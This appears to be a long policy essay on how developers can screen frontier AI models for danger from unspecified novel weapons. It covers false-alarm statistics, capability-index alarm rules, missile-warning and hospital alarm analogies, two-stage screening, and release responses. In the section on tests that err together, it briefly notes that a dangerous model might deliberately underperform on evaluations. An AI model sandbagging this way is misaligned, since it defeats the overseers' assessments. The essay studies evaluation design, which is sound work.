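|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.15% | 0.025% |
| 1% | 1.5% | 0.25% |
| 10% | 14% | 2.7% |

The flagged column is always about one and a half times the base rate because a flag multiplies the odds of danger by the *likelihood ratio*, *s*/*f*. This ratio compares how often the test flags dangerous models with how often it flags harmless ones, and here it is 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5. Odds of 1 to 99, for example, become 1.5 to 99.

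When the test does not flag a model, the ratio is (1 − *s*)/(1 − *f*) = 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25, which cuts the odds to a quarter. With these values, a low score is much more informative than a high one, as expected from the argument about necessary and sufficient abilities.

Reducing false positives would improve such a test more than raising its sensitivity. Raising the sensitivity from 0.9 to 1 would increase the likelihood ratio only to 1.67, while cutting the false-positive rate from 0.6 to 0.06 would increase it to 15. With that ratio and a base rate of 1%, a flagged model would have a 13% chance of being dangerous.

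### Three numbers that are hard to get

Nobody can estimate the base rate of dangerous models when the threat is unspecified. To count them, someone would have to recognize one, which takes some idea of the weapon. Doctors can estimate the base rate of a disease because they can follow patients and count how many turn out to have it.

A record of only harmless models would also leave the base rate uncertain. If *n* models have all been harmless, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the base rate is about 3/*n*, by a standard rule of thumb. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index covers 168 models released since the start of 2023. Even if all of them were shown to be harmless, the upper limit would be about 1.8%. This calculation also treats the next model as a random draw from the same pool, but the next model will probably be more capable than nearly all of those.

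The false-positive rate is easier to estimate. When dangerous models are rare, almost every flagged model is harmless, so *f* is close to the share of all models that the test flags. Sensitivity is the hardest of the three to estimate because measuring it requires some models known to be dangerous.

Assessors can still calculate the most that a flag could raise the probability that a model is dangerous. Sensitivity can't exceed 1, so the positive predictive value can't exceed the base rate divided by the share of models flagged. A test that flags 60% of models can therefore multiply the probability of danger by at most 1 / 0.6, or about 1.67, however well its designers chose the tasks. If the test flags every model, a flag doesn't change the probability.

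### An alarm on every new record

The simplest alarm would go off whenever a model beat all earlier ones. Epoch AI's index measures general ability rather than research ability, but it puts dated scores for the leading models on one scale, so it can be used to test such an alarm. GPT-4 scores about 126 and GPT-5 scores 150.

GPT-4 led the index for 352 days, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it on 29 February 2024. Epoch AI counts 17 leading models from then through June 2026, which led for a median of about seven weeks. Of these, OpenAI's o1 led the longest, for 98 days. An alarm triggered by every new record would have gone off 17 times in 28 months. If exactly one of those models had been dangerous, the alarm would have been right about 6% of the time.

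Some of the alarms would have come from score differences too small to trust. Epoch AI counts any increase as a change of leader and warns that several of these increases fall within the margin of error. For example, GPT-5 Pro beat GPT-5 by 0.29 points, but the 90% confidence interval for GPT-5 Pro's score is 3.6 points wide.

The list of records also changes when Epoch AI recalculates the index. In the edition behind the count of 17, Claude Fable 5 scored 161.00, just below GPT-5.5 Pro's 161.29. In Epoch AI's data from 1 September 2026, Fable 5 scored 162.48 and led GPT-5.5 Pro by 0.77 points. The later data also contain 17 records after GPT-4, so another model must have dropped off the list when Fable 5 joined it. A developer using this rule in June could have started an assessment, or skipped one, because of a statistical revision.

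Requiring a minimum gain would still leave many alarms. With the September data, an alarm that requires a score at least one point above that of the last model that set it off would have gone off 13 times.

### Alarms on level, speed and jumps

A developer could instead set the alarm at a fixed level, on the rate of change, or on a sudden jump. Replaying one simple version of each on the September data gives very different records:

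| Rule | Alarms from February 2024 through June 2026 | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Any new record | 17 | A new alarm about every seven weeks |
| Score above 145 | 1, for o3 in April 2025 | Stayed on |
| Record up by more than 10 points in a year | 1, for o1-mini in September 2024 | Stayed on |
| New record more than 5 points above the last | 2, for o1-mini in September 2024 and o1 in December 2024 | Silent through 20 more points of progress |

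The alarm at 145 points goes off once and then stays on. The claim behind it, that somebody can build a model this capable, has been true since April 2025, so it isn't a false alarm in the usual sense, but it gives no further information. About nine in ten of the 2026 models in the September data score above 145, including GPT-5.4 Nano, a small model. A test that flags nine models in ten can multiply the probability of danger by at most 1.1.

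A developer can avoid this by setting a new level each time a model passes the old one. But someone then has to justify each new level, and for an unspecified threat they have no known danger to base it on. If the levels are close together, the rule amounts to raising an alarm every time a model sets a record.

Waiting for more data makes an alarm based on the rate of change more reliable but also delays it. Epoch AI found that progress on the index sped up by 90% in April 2024, from about 8 points a year to about 15, using data up to December 2025, some 20 months after the change. A shorter series might have been enough to detect it, but any careful method needs several models released after the change to tell a new trend from a lucky release. The date is also open to argument, since Epoch AI's later analysis put the change at September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models,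 which work through a problem at length before answering.

The cruder rule in the table, a gain of more than 10 points in a year, would have triggered an alarm that same month. But the gain was only 10.45 points, so a limit of 11 would have delayed the alarm until December. Nearly two-thirds of the gain came from a single model, and nobody could have known in September whether the pace would last. It did last, so this alarm would have stayed on as well, but both limits are easy to choose well in hindsight.

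The jump rule can miss ability that grows in small steps, although it initially looks best because it goes off only twice, both times for a real change in how developers build models. Between o1 and Claude Fable 5, the record rose by almost 20 points, more than the two jumps combined, in steps of no more than 3.2 points. These small gains matter because, if a model needs a certain level of ability to help with a novel weapon, it can reach that level gradually as well as in one jump.

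A more refined version of the same idea is to compare each record with a trend. Epoch AI publishes a band for each of two trends, and the next record should fall inside the band nine times out of ten. For the older trend of 6 points a year, o1-mini was just inside the band and o1 was about three and a half points above it. For the trend since September 2024, which is 14 points a year, all 13 records are inside the band. This result is partly circular, because Epoch AI fitted the line to those same 13 models.

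After o1, an assessor would have faced an awkward choice between keeping the old trend and adopting the new one. Nearly every later record would have set off an alarm under the old trend. Switching to the new trend would have meant no alarms, because very fast progress was now expected. This kind of alarm detects departures from the trend, so it can miss a dangerous model whose capabilities are in line with it.

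### When a false alarm is worth bearing

A flag that is wrong 98.5% of the time can still be worth acting on if the action is cheap. Suppose an action costs *C* whether or not the model is dangerous, and averts a loss of *L* if it is. With a probability of danger *P*, the expected benefit is *PL*, so acting pays when:

*P* > *C* / *L*

If the loss would be $100 billion, a $5 million assessment is worthwhile when the probability of danger is above 0.005%, while a restriction on the model that costs its users and developer $10 billion is worthwhile only above 10%. With a 1.5% probability of danger, the alarm therefore justifies the assessment, which has an expected benefit of $1.5 billion, but not the restriction. These figures are illustrative, but $5 million is a plausible price for an assessment, since Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial cost $1.9 million.

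*L* is the loss that the action would avert, and an assessment averts a loss only if it finds the danger and someone acts on the finding. If that happened just one time in ten, the probability would have to be above 0.05% to justify the assessment. A 1.5% probability after an alarm is still well above that.

The rule also exposes a weakness in the case for having an alarm. At a base rate of 1%, a model the test doesn't flag still has a 0.25% chance of being dangerous, fifty times the probability needed to justify a $5 million assessment. On these numbers, a developer should assess every model and could ignore the alarm. At that base rate, the alarm would change the right decision only for actions costing between about $250 million and $1.5 billion. It would change the decision about the $5 million assessment only if the base rate were between roughly 0.003% and 0.02%.

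However, the main limit may be the supply of specialists rather than money. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the largest developers, explains in *Frontier Capability Assessments* that broad automated tests are quick to run, while expert red-teaming and trials with people require specialists and take much more time. If there are only enough specialists to examine a few models a year, an alarm can help decide which ones, even though every model would be worth examining.

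Whether a restriction is worthwhile depends heavily on the size of the loss. If the loss were $10 trillion, the $10 billion restriction would be worth its cost at any threat probability above 0.1%, and the 1.5% probability after an alarm is fifteen times that. Anthropic's CB-2 threshold concerns damage comparable to COVID-19's or worse, so a loss far above $100 billion is plausible. But nobody knows *L* for an unspecified threat any better than *p*, and a large enough guess would justify restricting anything. The cost is also uncertain because it includes any beneficial research the restriction prevents.

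People who disagree about research proxies probably differ most on how large a disaster they imagine. Two people can accept the same test and the same 1.5% and still reach opposite conclusions about a restriction, because one imagines a disaster a hundred times larger. They would have much less reason to disagree about an assessment, which is worth doing under almost any of these assumptions.

### False alarms in missile warning

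The American system for detecting a nuclear attack is a well-documented case of people living with a high rate of false alarms because a missed attack would be so costly. After several alarming failures, two senators investigated it. Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, described how satellites looked for the heat of a missile's engine while radars on the ground looked for the missile itself. Duty officers at four command posts then evaluated anything suspicious in up to three stages, each involving more senior people:

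| Stage | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display conferences, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display conferences, possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment conferences | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack conferences, which bring in the president | 0 | 0 |

Officers evaluated a possible threat about twice a week, on top of nearly seven routine conferences a day. None of the possible threats was an attack, so the system's positive predictive value for that period was zero. When the base rate of attacks is zero, every alarm is false however good the sensors are, so this result doesn't prove that the system was bad. The absence of attacks also meant that nobody could calculate the system's sensitivity to a real one from its operating record.

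The four threat assessment conferences had four different causes. A radar picked up a rocket body falling out of orbit. Somebody accidentally fed simulated attack data into the live computers. The Soviet Union launched four missiles from submarines for troop training, and one seemed to have an unusual course. Finally, a computer chip failed.

In the chip failure of 3 June 1980, a display at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers, showed two missiles heading for the United States and, 18 seconds later, more. Bomber crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines. Within minutes officers concluded that the data were wrong, because the sensors showed nothing, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and displays at different command posts showed different attacks. The faulty chip had been putting the digit 2 at random into a test message that should have contained only zeros.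 Even after the commander had confirmed that there was no threat, a command aircraft in the Pacific took off because the procedure was already under way.

Hart and Goldwater called the order to the bomber crews prudent. The order made sense because starting engines takes few resources and is easy to reverse, while bombers caught on the ground in a real attack would be lost. The senators also recognized that the sensors had to be sensitive enough to detect every launch without overwhelming the officers with irrelevant detections, a balance they called "a continuing problem".

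During one false warning, President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was about to telephone him when word came that it was an error, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*. A declassified document published by the Archive shows that officials worried false alarms might cause people to ignore a real one. After the June failures, Strategic Air Command told its duty officers that under most conditions they should compare the warning with data straight from the sensors before alerting the crews. False events continued after repairs, according to *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, a 1985 report by GAO, Congress's auditors.

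False alarms are much easier to identify in missile warning than when general research capability is used as a warning sign. Officers could dismiss a false missile alarm within minutes by checking a second kind of sensor, which would show nothing if there were no missile. An assessor who examines a flagged model for months and finds nothing may still not know whether the alarm was false.

### Alarm fatigue

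In medicine, the officials' worry about ignored alarms is called *alarm fatigue*. Staff stop responding properly to alarms because so many are false or unimportant. In *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) recorded every alarm from the monitors on 77 intensive care beds in one hospital for 31 days. They counted 2,558,760 alarms, including 187 audible ones per bed per day. Specialist nurses checked 12,671 alarms that had signalled one of six kinds of abnormal heart rhythm and found that 88.8% were false.

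Even correct alarms were not always useful. Of 168 correct alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerous heart rhythm, 93% were for episodes too short to need treatment. *An algorithm strategy for precise patient monitoring in a connected healthcare enterprise* reports that, in the same hospital data, the share of correct alarms ranged from 3.3% for one type to 68.7% for another. A single reliability figure for a whole warning system can therefore hide which of its alarms deserve attention.

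Drew and colleagues counted alarms but did not measure how staff reacted, so the evidence of harm comes from other sources. They describe a patient who died in 2010 after repeated low-heart-rate alarms that nobody on the unit remembered hearing. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed. *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* cites research in which nurses ignored alarms or inappropriately turned them off, and notes that US regulators attributed deaths to the problem.

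Some hospital patients have an irregular heartbeat called atrial fibrillation all the time, and their monitors kept sounding for it. Drew and colleagues recommended that monitors sound an alarm only when the condition starts or stops. A capability alarm set at a fixed level could work the same way. It would report the first model to pass that level, then stay silent until assessors set the next one.

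The hospital results are unlikely to carry over exactly. A nurse hears hundreds of alarms a day, while the alarm on every new record would have sounded about once every seven weeks, so noise and distraction would not be a problem, but mistrust might be. An assessment team that had examined 17 models in a row and found nothing would have some reason to expect nothing from the eighteenth, and managers would have some reason to cut the team's budget. Missile warning officers had far more false alarms and kept responding, but they had trained for it, followed fixed procedures, and could settle each case quickly.

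If people stop taking an alarm seriously, a less sensitive test can catch more of the dangerous models. In the earlier example, 10 of the 1,000 models are dangerous. The first test flags 603 models, including 9 of the dangerous ones, but if weary assessors properly examine only half of those flagged, they will reach four or five of the 9 on average. A stricter test with a sensitivity of 0.6 and a false-positive rate of 0.05 flags about 56 models, including 6 dangerous ones, and assessors will reach all 6 if they properly examine every flagged model.

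## Two-stage screening: a broad test, then a targeted one

A developer that can't examine every model closely can start by running a broad test that needs few resources, such as a research proxy, on all of them. The models it flags then get a *targeted assessment*, a more resource-intensive examination focused on one kind of danger. Doctors screen for many diseases this way, and it works because they know what the second test should look for. For an unspecified threat, assessors have plenty of broad tests, but it is much less clear what a targeted assessment should look for.

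### The Frontier Model Forum's sequence

In April 2025 the Frontier Model Forum described three kinds of assessment, which a developer can use in order of cost:

1. *Comparison with earlier models.* The developer runs automated benchmarks on the new model and on models it has already assessed. It can stop here if the new model is weaker than one it judged safe without safeguards. It can also stop if the new model is about as capable as one that safeguards made safe, as long as the new model will have the same safeguards.
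2. *Tests of bottleneck skills.* Experts identify the barriers that keep most people from causing the harm, and assessors test whether the model removes them. If novices using the model still do much worse than experts on a key task, that barrier is probably still in place.
3. *Simulation of a threat.* People work through a safe imitation of a large part of the attack, some with the model and some without. Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial was of this kind.

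In practice, developers may run these at the same time or go back and repeat one.

To compare a model with earlier ones, the Forum favours tests that correlate strongly with general ability, such as tests of mathematical reasoning and scientific understanding. A developer can then estimate how good the model is in a dangerous field without testing that field exhaustively. The Forum also suggests measuring how well a model predicts scientific text during training, which gives a signal before the model is ready for ordinary benchmarks. The first step can be used for unspecified threats only because it relies on general ability.

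The Forum says developers may prefer to send too many models on for further testing, because missing a dangerous ability is worse than running an extra test. Many also decide in advance that a certain gain in score, or a certain length of time, will trigger a fuller assessment even if the model seems far from dangerous. A new kind of ability can trigger one too. For instance, a model that gained a new way of helping with laboratory work might deserve a thorough assessment even if its benchmark scores were ordinary.

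The Forum acknowledges several weaknesses. Benchmarks are often only indirectly related to real harm, and developers rarely check properly what the benchmarks measure. Experts can also choose the wrong bottleneck. In the Forum's example, experts agree that coming up with the idea is a bottleneck for new biological threats, but a model that fails a test of ideas might still help in ways nobody tested. Assessors also usually test one model at a time, although an attacker could use one model for ideas and another to put them into practice, and ten models make 45 possible pairs.

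The last two steps require a threat that somebody has described. So does the first, because the developer must have judged the earlier model safe with respect to a particular threat. For an unspecified threat, the main evidence that an older model is safe may be that people have used it for months without a catastrophe. This is weak evidence, since a secret weapons project could take years.

### Yellow lines and red lines

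*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2025) uses two levels of danger instead of a series of tests. A *red line* marks an unacceptable outcome. A *yellow line* is an early-warning indicator based on a concrete scenario that could lead to that outcome. Developers can release a model in the green zone, below the yellow line, with routine monitoring. A model in the yellow zone needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. If a model is in the red zone, the developer must suspend its development, release or both.

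The laboratory assessed 18 models in seven areas of risk. No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. In biology and chemistry, the laboratory could not rule out that most of the models were in the yellow zone, and it said that a firmer conclusion would require detailed threat modelling and closer assessment. The broad tests had thus flagged most of the models, and the targeted assessment was still to come. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) published an update in February 2026 that covered five areas, but not biology or chemistry.

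These results are now old. *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from the Beijing-based organisation Concordia AI, reported in August 2026 that the group's risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a "key threshold".

Concordia AI and the Shanghai laboratory issued version 2.0 of the underlying framework in July 2026. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) applied its red and yellow lines to open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. It recommends simplified checks for models well below the best closed models, standard tests for those level with them, and the most intensive tests plus an outside audit for those that surpass them. Assessors therefore use a model's general ability to decide how closely to examine it, much as they do in the Forum's sequence. Developers should also retest the affected parts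 of a model after any material change to its training data, design, tools or form of release.

A false alarm has greater consequences under the Chinese scheme, because crossing a yellow line leads to stronger safeguards, while a flag from the Forum's first step leads only to more tests. Yellow lines are also poorly suited to unspecified threats, since nobody can write a concrete scenario for a weapon that nobody has described. A red line could in principle cover such a weapon, because mass death is unacceptable however it comes about, but assessors still need some idea of the route to judge whether a model has brought that outcome closer.

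### Training compute as a first stage

Some laws use an even cruder first stage, the amount of computation used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must then evaluate the model and reduce the risks, although it can contest the presumption. In the United States, President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data was mainly biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California adopted the 10²⁶ figure in its frontier AI law later that year.

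A developer knows roughly how much computation it will use before training begins, and a model can't lower the figure by answering badly. In Ren and colleagues' data, training compute also predicted hazardous biology knowledge at least as well as a dozen benchmarks did. But a fixed compute limit goes out of date in two ways. The leading developers soon exceed it with every major model, so it can no longer be used to choose between them. Better algorithms also let smaller projects reach the same ability with less computation. If the amount needed fell by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10²⁵ operations today would take about 4 × 10²³ in three years and would fall below the limit.

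Another weakness is that a specialized tool can be dangerous without being large. The much lower limit for biological models in Biden's order was a sensible answer to this. The Forum describes some developers taking a similar approach internally. They let models below a compute cut-off skip the assessments unless the models have specialized abilities, such as those gained from training on biological sequences.

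### What the second test adds

The earlier example had 1,000 models, 10 of them dangerous. The broad test flagged 603, including 9 of the dangerous ones, so a flagged model had a 1.5% chance of being dangerous. Suppose assessors now give those 603 a targeted test that flags 80% of dangerous models (a sensitivity of 0.8) and 10% of harmless ones (a false-positive rate of 0.1):

| Result | Dangerous models | Harmless models | Chance that such a model is dangerous |
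|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared by the broad test | 1 | 396 | 0.25% |
| Flagged, then cleared by the targeted test | 1.8 | 534.6 | 0.34% |
| Flagged by both | 7.2 | 59.4 | 10.8% |

The second test raises the probability of danger from 1.5% to 10.8%. In the earlier illustration, a $10 billion restriction on a model was worthwhile only if the probability was above 10%, so the second test could just justify it. However, the two tests together catch only 72% of the dangerous models (0.9 × 0.8), fewer than either would alone. A model that passes the targeted test is also slightly more likely to be dangerous than one that passed the broad test, because the broad test flagged it.

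If assessors skipped the broad test and gave all 1,000 models the targeted one, they would catch 8 dangerous models instead of 7.2, but they would have to run 397 more assessments. At $5 million each, those would cost about $2 billion, which is cheap if each extra catch averts a $100 billion loss. As with the alarm itself, the case for a broad first test depends more on the shortage of specialists than on money.

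These figures assume an agreed definition of what result counts as a flag. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) finds that most danger thresholds are qualitative, and that a phrase such as "meaningful uplift" identifies the right concern but doesn't give a number that could be enforced consistently. If two assessors set different thresholds, they will get different sensitivities for the same targeted test.

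### Why the two tests may err together

The calculation also assumes that the targeted test is no more likely to flag a harmless model if the broad test has already flagged it. This is probably false. Suppose developers measured the 10% false-positive rate on a wide range of harmless models, only a third of which would have set off the broad test. If all the false positives fell within that third, the rate there would be 30%. The targeted test would then flag 178 of the 594 harmless models instead of 59. The chance that a model flagged by both tests is dangerous would fall from 10.8% to 3.9%, which is too low to justify the $10 billion restriction.

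Two tests err together in this way when general ability drives both scores. Suppose each score depends partly on general ability, *g*, and partly on something specific to that test, *e*:

score on the broad test = *a* × *g* + *e*₁

score on the targeted test = *b* × *g* + *e*₂

If *g* and both scores have a variance of 1 and the specific parts are unrelated, the correlation between the tests is *a* × *b*. Two tests that each correlate with general ability at 0.85 will therefore correlate with each other at about 0.72, even if they have nothing else in common. A very capable but harmless model will tend to set off both tests because of its general ability.

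A false-positive rate of 30% is only slightly higher than we would expect from ordinary benchmarks. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. If the first test flags a third of harmless models and the second flags a tenth, the same correlation among those models would mean that the second test also flags about 26% of the harmless models flagged by the first, assuming the scores follow a bell curve.

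General ability seems to drive scores on some tests that look specialized. Liu and colleagues gave models security challenges that required breaking into a computer system and finding a hidden piece of text. Success correlated strongly with general reasoning ability. Ren and colleagues found the same for written questions on hazardous biology and chemistry, so a targeted test made of such questions would mostly measure what the broad test already measures.

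One benefit of the overlap is that the targeted test may catch more than 80% of the dangerous models that set off the broad test, since those models are probably strong in general. But even if it caught all of them, the chance that a model flagged by both tests is dangerous would rise only from 3.9% to 4.8%, because false positives would still far outnumber the dangerous models.

Both tests can also miss the same dangerous model, because it might refuse to answer, lack the right tools or deliberately underperform on both. Two-stage screening makes this worse, since a model that does badly on the broad test never reaches the targeted one. Vaccaro and colleagues propose running trials with people when their benchmark-based forecast of uplift passes a set level, and also as occasional spot checks. Spot checks on cleared models are the only way to find out what the broad test misses, but they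 are unlikely to find a dangerous model if the test misses few. In the example, the broad test cleared 397 models, one of them dangerous, so a random check of 20 would have about a 5% chance of including it.

A better remedy is to choose a second test that measures something different. Missile warning officers did this by checking satellites against radars. For AI, the closest equivalent is probably a trial of physical laboratory work, since models' help at the bench has differed so much from their help at the computer. A long project in which things go wrong could also work as the second test. In Liu and colleagues' study, models solved the easier security challenges quickly but consistently failed those that needed long planning, and they rarely recovered from a failed first attempt. Newer models may well have improved at this.

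### Bottlenecks that many weapons share

Makers of weapons based on unrelated science can still face some of the same practical problems. They have to make an untried design work, find the causes of undocumented failures, produce the result reliably and obtain what the project needs. Assessors could test whether a model helps people with these problems in harmless projects, without knowing what the weapon is.

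Broad tests would need specialists to agree on which barriers stopped past weapons programmes, and enough different projects that a model couldn't do well just by knowing one field. Some existing tests come close, such as the bacteriophage and rare-earth projects that Anthropic used for Mythos 5.2. Reilly and colleagues' test of laboratory decisions measures quite directly how well a model chooses what to try next after an experiment, which is one shared bottleneck.

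These tests are most useful for ruling out danger from a model. If almost every weapon requires a step that people still can't complete with the model's help, it matters less which weapon they have in mind. But a list of barriers from past programmes may not apply to a new weapon, which might attract its makers precisely because it avoids the step that stopped everyone else. A model that failed the tests could still help with such a weapon. Passing the tests is also weak evidence of danger by itself, because the same skills serve beneficial research.

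### Expert search in secret

A more direct approach is to ask experts to look for new threats with the model's help. If they find one, assessors have a specific threat that they can break into steps and take through the rest of the Forum's sequence. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) includes this kind of search in its criteria for judging developers' policies. Under those criteria, the developer's staff and outsiders should both run open-ended exercises that could identify entirely new areas of risk. The developer should justify the time, access and expertise it provides for these exercises, and any new risk they identify should lead to further threat modelling.

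The search has to be secret because, if it succeeds, it produces a description of a new weapon. It would need vetted experts, secure computers and prior agreement on who may learn the result. Secrecy makes the search hard to check. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that national AI safety institutes keep study plans in a restricted archive and have independent experts review the methods before the work starts. This would allow some outside scrutiny without publication.

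Anthropic's two-day red-teaming of Opus 4.6 is the closest trial the company has described publicly. A serious search would take much longer. It would also need a comparison group, because experts might come up with the same frightening ideas without the model. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend testing people alone, the AI alone and the two together.

A search that finds nothing can't prove that there is nothing to find, but two teams working separately could estimate how much they have missed. Ecologists use the same method to count animals. If one team finds *n*₁ threats, the other finds *n*₂, and *m* of them are the same, then:

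estimated total = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

Suppose one team finds six threats and the other finds five, with three in common. The estimated total is 6 × 5 / 3 = 10. The teams have found eight different threats, so about two remain. With numbers this small the estimate is very rough, and it assumes that the teams search independently. Teams with similar training will tend to find the same threats and miss the same ones, which makes the estimate too low. The teams should therefore come from different fields, though both could still miss a threat from a field that neither knows.

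### Limit evaluations

Karnofsky defines a limit evaluation as the hardest test of a dangerous ability that assessors could in principle run within about a year. For novel chemical and biological weapons, he suggests recruiting people with the kind of expertise found in a second-tier state programme and testing whether the model lets these recruits do harmless tasks that normally take top experts. He cites the Nth Country Experiment, in which newly trained physicists designed a nuclear weapon, as a precedent.

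The full test is a last check if AI improves quickly, and it gives designers of cheaper tests a target. If a cheap test measures a skill that people would need for the full test, a model that fails the cheap test would probably fail the full one too. Passing the full test wouldn't prove that a model is dangerous, because real projects meet obstacles that a controlled test leaves out. But Karnofsky argues that by then there would be no practical way to learn more, so developers should assume that the model may well be dangerous.

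For known threats, Hong and colleagues' trial comes close to a limit evaluation. Repeating it for novel weapons would be much harder, partly because of the number of people required. Vaccaro and colleagues want trials to have at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would cause concern, such as a fivefold uplift. If 5% of people succeed without the model, a trial needs about 80 people in each group to have a 95% chance of detecting a fivefold rise to 25%. Hong and colleagues had almost exactly that many. But a trial for novel weapons would need to test teams of highly trained scientists instead of individuals, and nobody is likely to recruit 160 such teams. Most earlier trials were smaller than Hong and colleagues'. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine published results, four of which don't give the number of participants, and the largest of the others had 100 people divided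 among four groups.

Assessors can't match the difficulty of the harmless task to that of an unspecified weapon, so they might also set a task that is harder than making the weapon, and a dangerous model could fail it. The result becomes less reliable over time. The Forum notes that people often find better prompts and tools soon after a model's release, and suggests that developers allow a margin for this or treat a result as valid only for a limited period.

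### Rediscovery tests

In a rediscovery test, assessors withhold a known breakthrough from a model and see whether it can make the discovery by itself. This measures invention more directly than the other approaches, and assessors can grade the result because they already know the answer. They need a breakthrough that appears nowhere in the model's training data or in anything it can look up.

The mirror-biology exercise was such a test, and Kirgis and colleagues applied a similar idea to AI research by using unpublished papers. In another case, in 2025, José Penadés's group at Imperial College London asked Google's AI co-scientist, a system that proposes hypotheses, how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. The group had worked out the answer but not published it, and the system's leading suggestion matched it. However, the system had access to an earlier paper by the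 group that already contained an important part of the answer. The result was still good, but the system had less to work out than it first seemed.

Tests based on older breakthroughs can leak the answer in the same way. Assessors could train a model only on text from before December 1938 and ask what happens when neutrons strike uranium. But the German chemist Ida Noddack had suggested in print in 1934 that the nucleus might break into large pieces, though few physicists took her seriously. The question also gives the model a large hint by naming uranium, which Szilard had not known to look at. And there is far less text from before 1939 than a modern model trains on, so the result would be weak evidence about today's leading models.

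For those models, assessors have to use recent or unpublished breakthroughs, which are scarce and can usually be used only once. With so few tests, even complete failure isn't very reassuring. If a model misses all ten breakthroughs, its true success rate could still be as high as 26% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval). Someone who could try many leads could succeed with a much lower rate. Assessors can also test only for discoveries that people have already made, so they would learn little about ideas that come easily to an AI but not to people. And since most safe examples come from beneficial science, a good score would again partly reflect general research ability.

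### Fitting both stages into the weeks before a release

In 2025 the Forum estimated that automated comparisons take days, while bottleneck tests take between a few days and a couple of weeks for a model near a threshold, or longer if the first results are worrying. A developer could therefore plausibly test only one of the four targets, shared bottlenecks, between finishing a model and releasing it, and only with written or computer-based tasks. Rediscovery tests can be quick to run once somebody has found suitable breakthroughs, but each new model may already have trained on the breakthroughs used in the last test.

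Trials with people take much longer. Vaccaro and colleagues estimate that large studies take months to plan, run and analyse. A team running eight-week trials like Hong and colleagues' back to back would complete six or seven a year. Epoch AI's index has had a new leader about seven times a year since early 2024, so the team would gradually fall behind even if it tested only the leading models and spent no time on planning.

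A developer could start earlier by testing a version of the model that is still in training. The Forum says some developers are trying this but can't yet reliably confirm that later changes leave the model's abilities within known limits. It also suggests running the largest trials at regular intervals to measure the risk from current AI in general, then applying the results to particular models by comparison. This works well for models weaker than the one in the trial but badly for a new leading model, which is stronger by definition. At Epoch AI's recent rate of 14 points a year, a leading model released six months after a trial would be about seven points ahead of the best model available for the trial, which is more than half the gap between GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5.

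Developers can also release a model to a small group while the longer tests continue. The Forum considers this reasonable when the main worry is people with few resources, who could do little harm unless the model were widely available. A limited release helps less with novel weapons, because the groups most likely to develop one might be able to steal the model. The Forum warns that theft could happen even during training.

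A developer can't recall an open-weight model once its weights are public, so any extra time for testing has to come before then. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.AI staged the release of GLM-5.3 because of its dual-use risks. According to Tse and colleagues, vetted security partners tested the model first, other users then got access through Z.AI's own service, and the company published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Evaluations of known threats have an end because assessors can list the tests in advance, but a search for unspecified threats could go on indefinitely. A developer would therefore have to decide beforehand how long to search and accept that a threat might be discovered soon after the search ends.

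## What an alarm should set off

How useful a warning is depends on the response it triggers. A developer that hasn't chosen its response in advance has to choose one in the weeks before a release, when it has a strong commercial reason to do little.

The less burdensome a response is, the less evidence it needs, because an action is worthwhile whenever the expected loss it prevents outweighs its burden. Reversibility also matters, because a developer can later lift an unnecessary restriction but can't recover stolen model weights (the file of numbers that makes up a trained model). So it makes sense to protect the weights on weaker evidence than the burden alone would suggest.

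| Response | Who bears the cost | Reversible? | Evidence that could justify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| More testing | The developer and scarce specialists | Yes | A weak research signal |
| Notice to a government body | The developer, which gives up some secrecy | Not entirely | A weak research signal |
| Monitoring of use | Users, who lose some privacy | Mostly, if the developer deletes the records | A weak signal to keep records, and something more specific to read them closely |
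| Stronger protection of weights | The developer, whose staff may work more slowly | Yes, but it takes a long time to build | A weak signal, if much stronger models are on the way |
| Advanced science functions for verified users only | Researchers who can't get in | Yes, apart from lost research time | Evidence of danger in a particular field |
| Delayed release | Every user | Yes, apart from lost time | An unfinished assessment for a short delay, a named danger for a long one |

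The first four don't require anyone to know what the weapon is, so a research proxy can support them. Notifying a government could even help identify the weapon. Anthropic cites a 2026 assessment by US intelligence agencies that several states probably maintain active offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. An agency that follows those programmes might recognize a danger in a test result that looks harmless to a developer.

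Existing proposals for notifying governments don't quite cover a sharp rise in a model's research ability. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed that developers report critical safety incidents to a government agency within 15 days. These incidents include stolen weights and deaths or injuries from loss of control of a model, but not a sharp rise in research ability. Developers would instead describe such a rise in the public report that accompanies a new model, or in a risk report every six months. A private notice to the government before release would take little extra work and could arrive much earlier.

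A research score alone can hardly justify a long delay, because everyone goes without the model and nobody can say what finding would end the delay. A developer can, however, quickly withdraw a model that runs on its own computers. Anthropic suspended access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 soon after their launch and later restored it. *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, an archive page from the software vendor Bike4Mind, dates the suspension to 12 June and attributes it to a US export-control directive, not to a finding about weapons.

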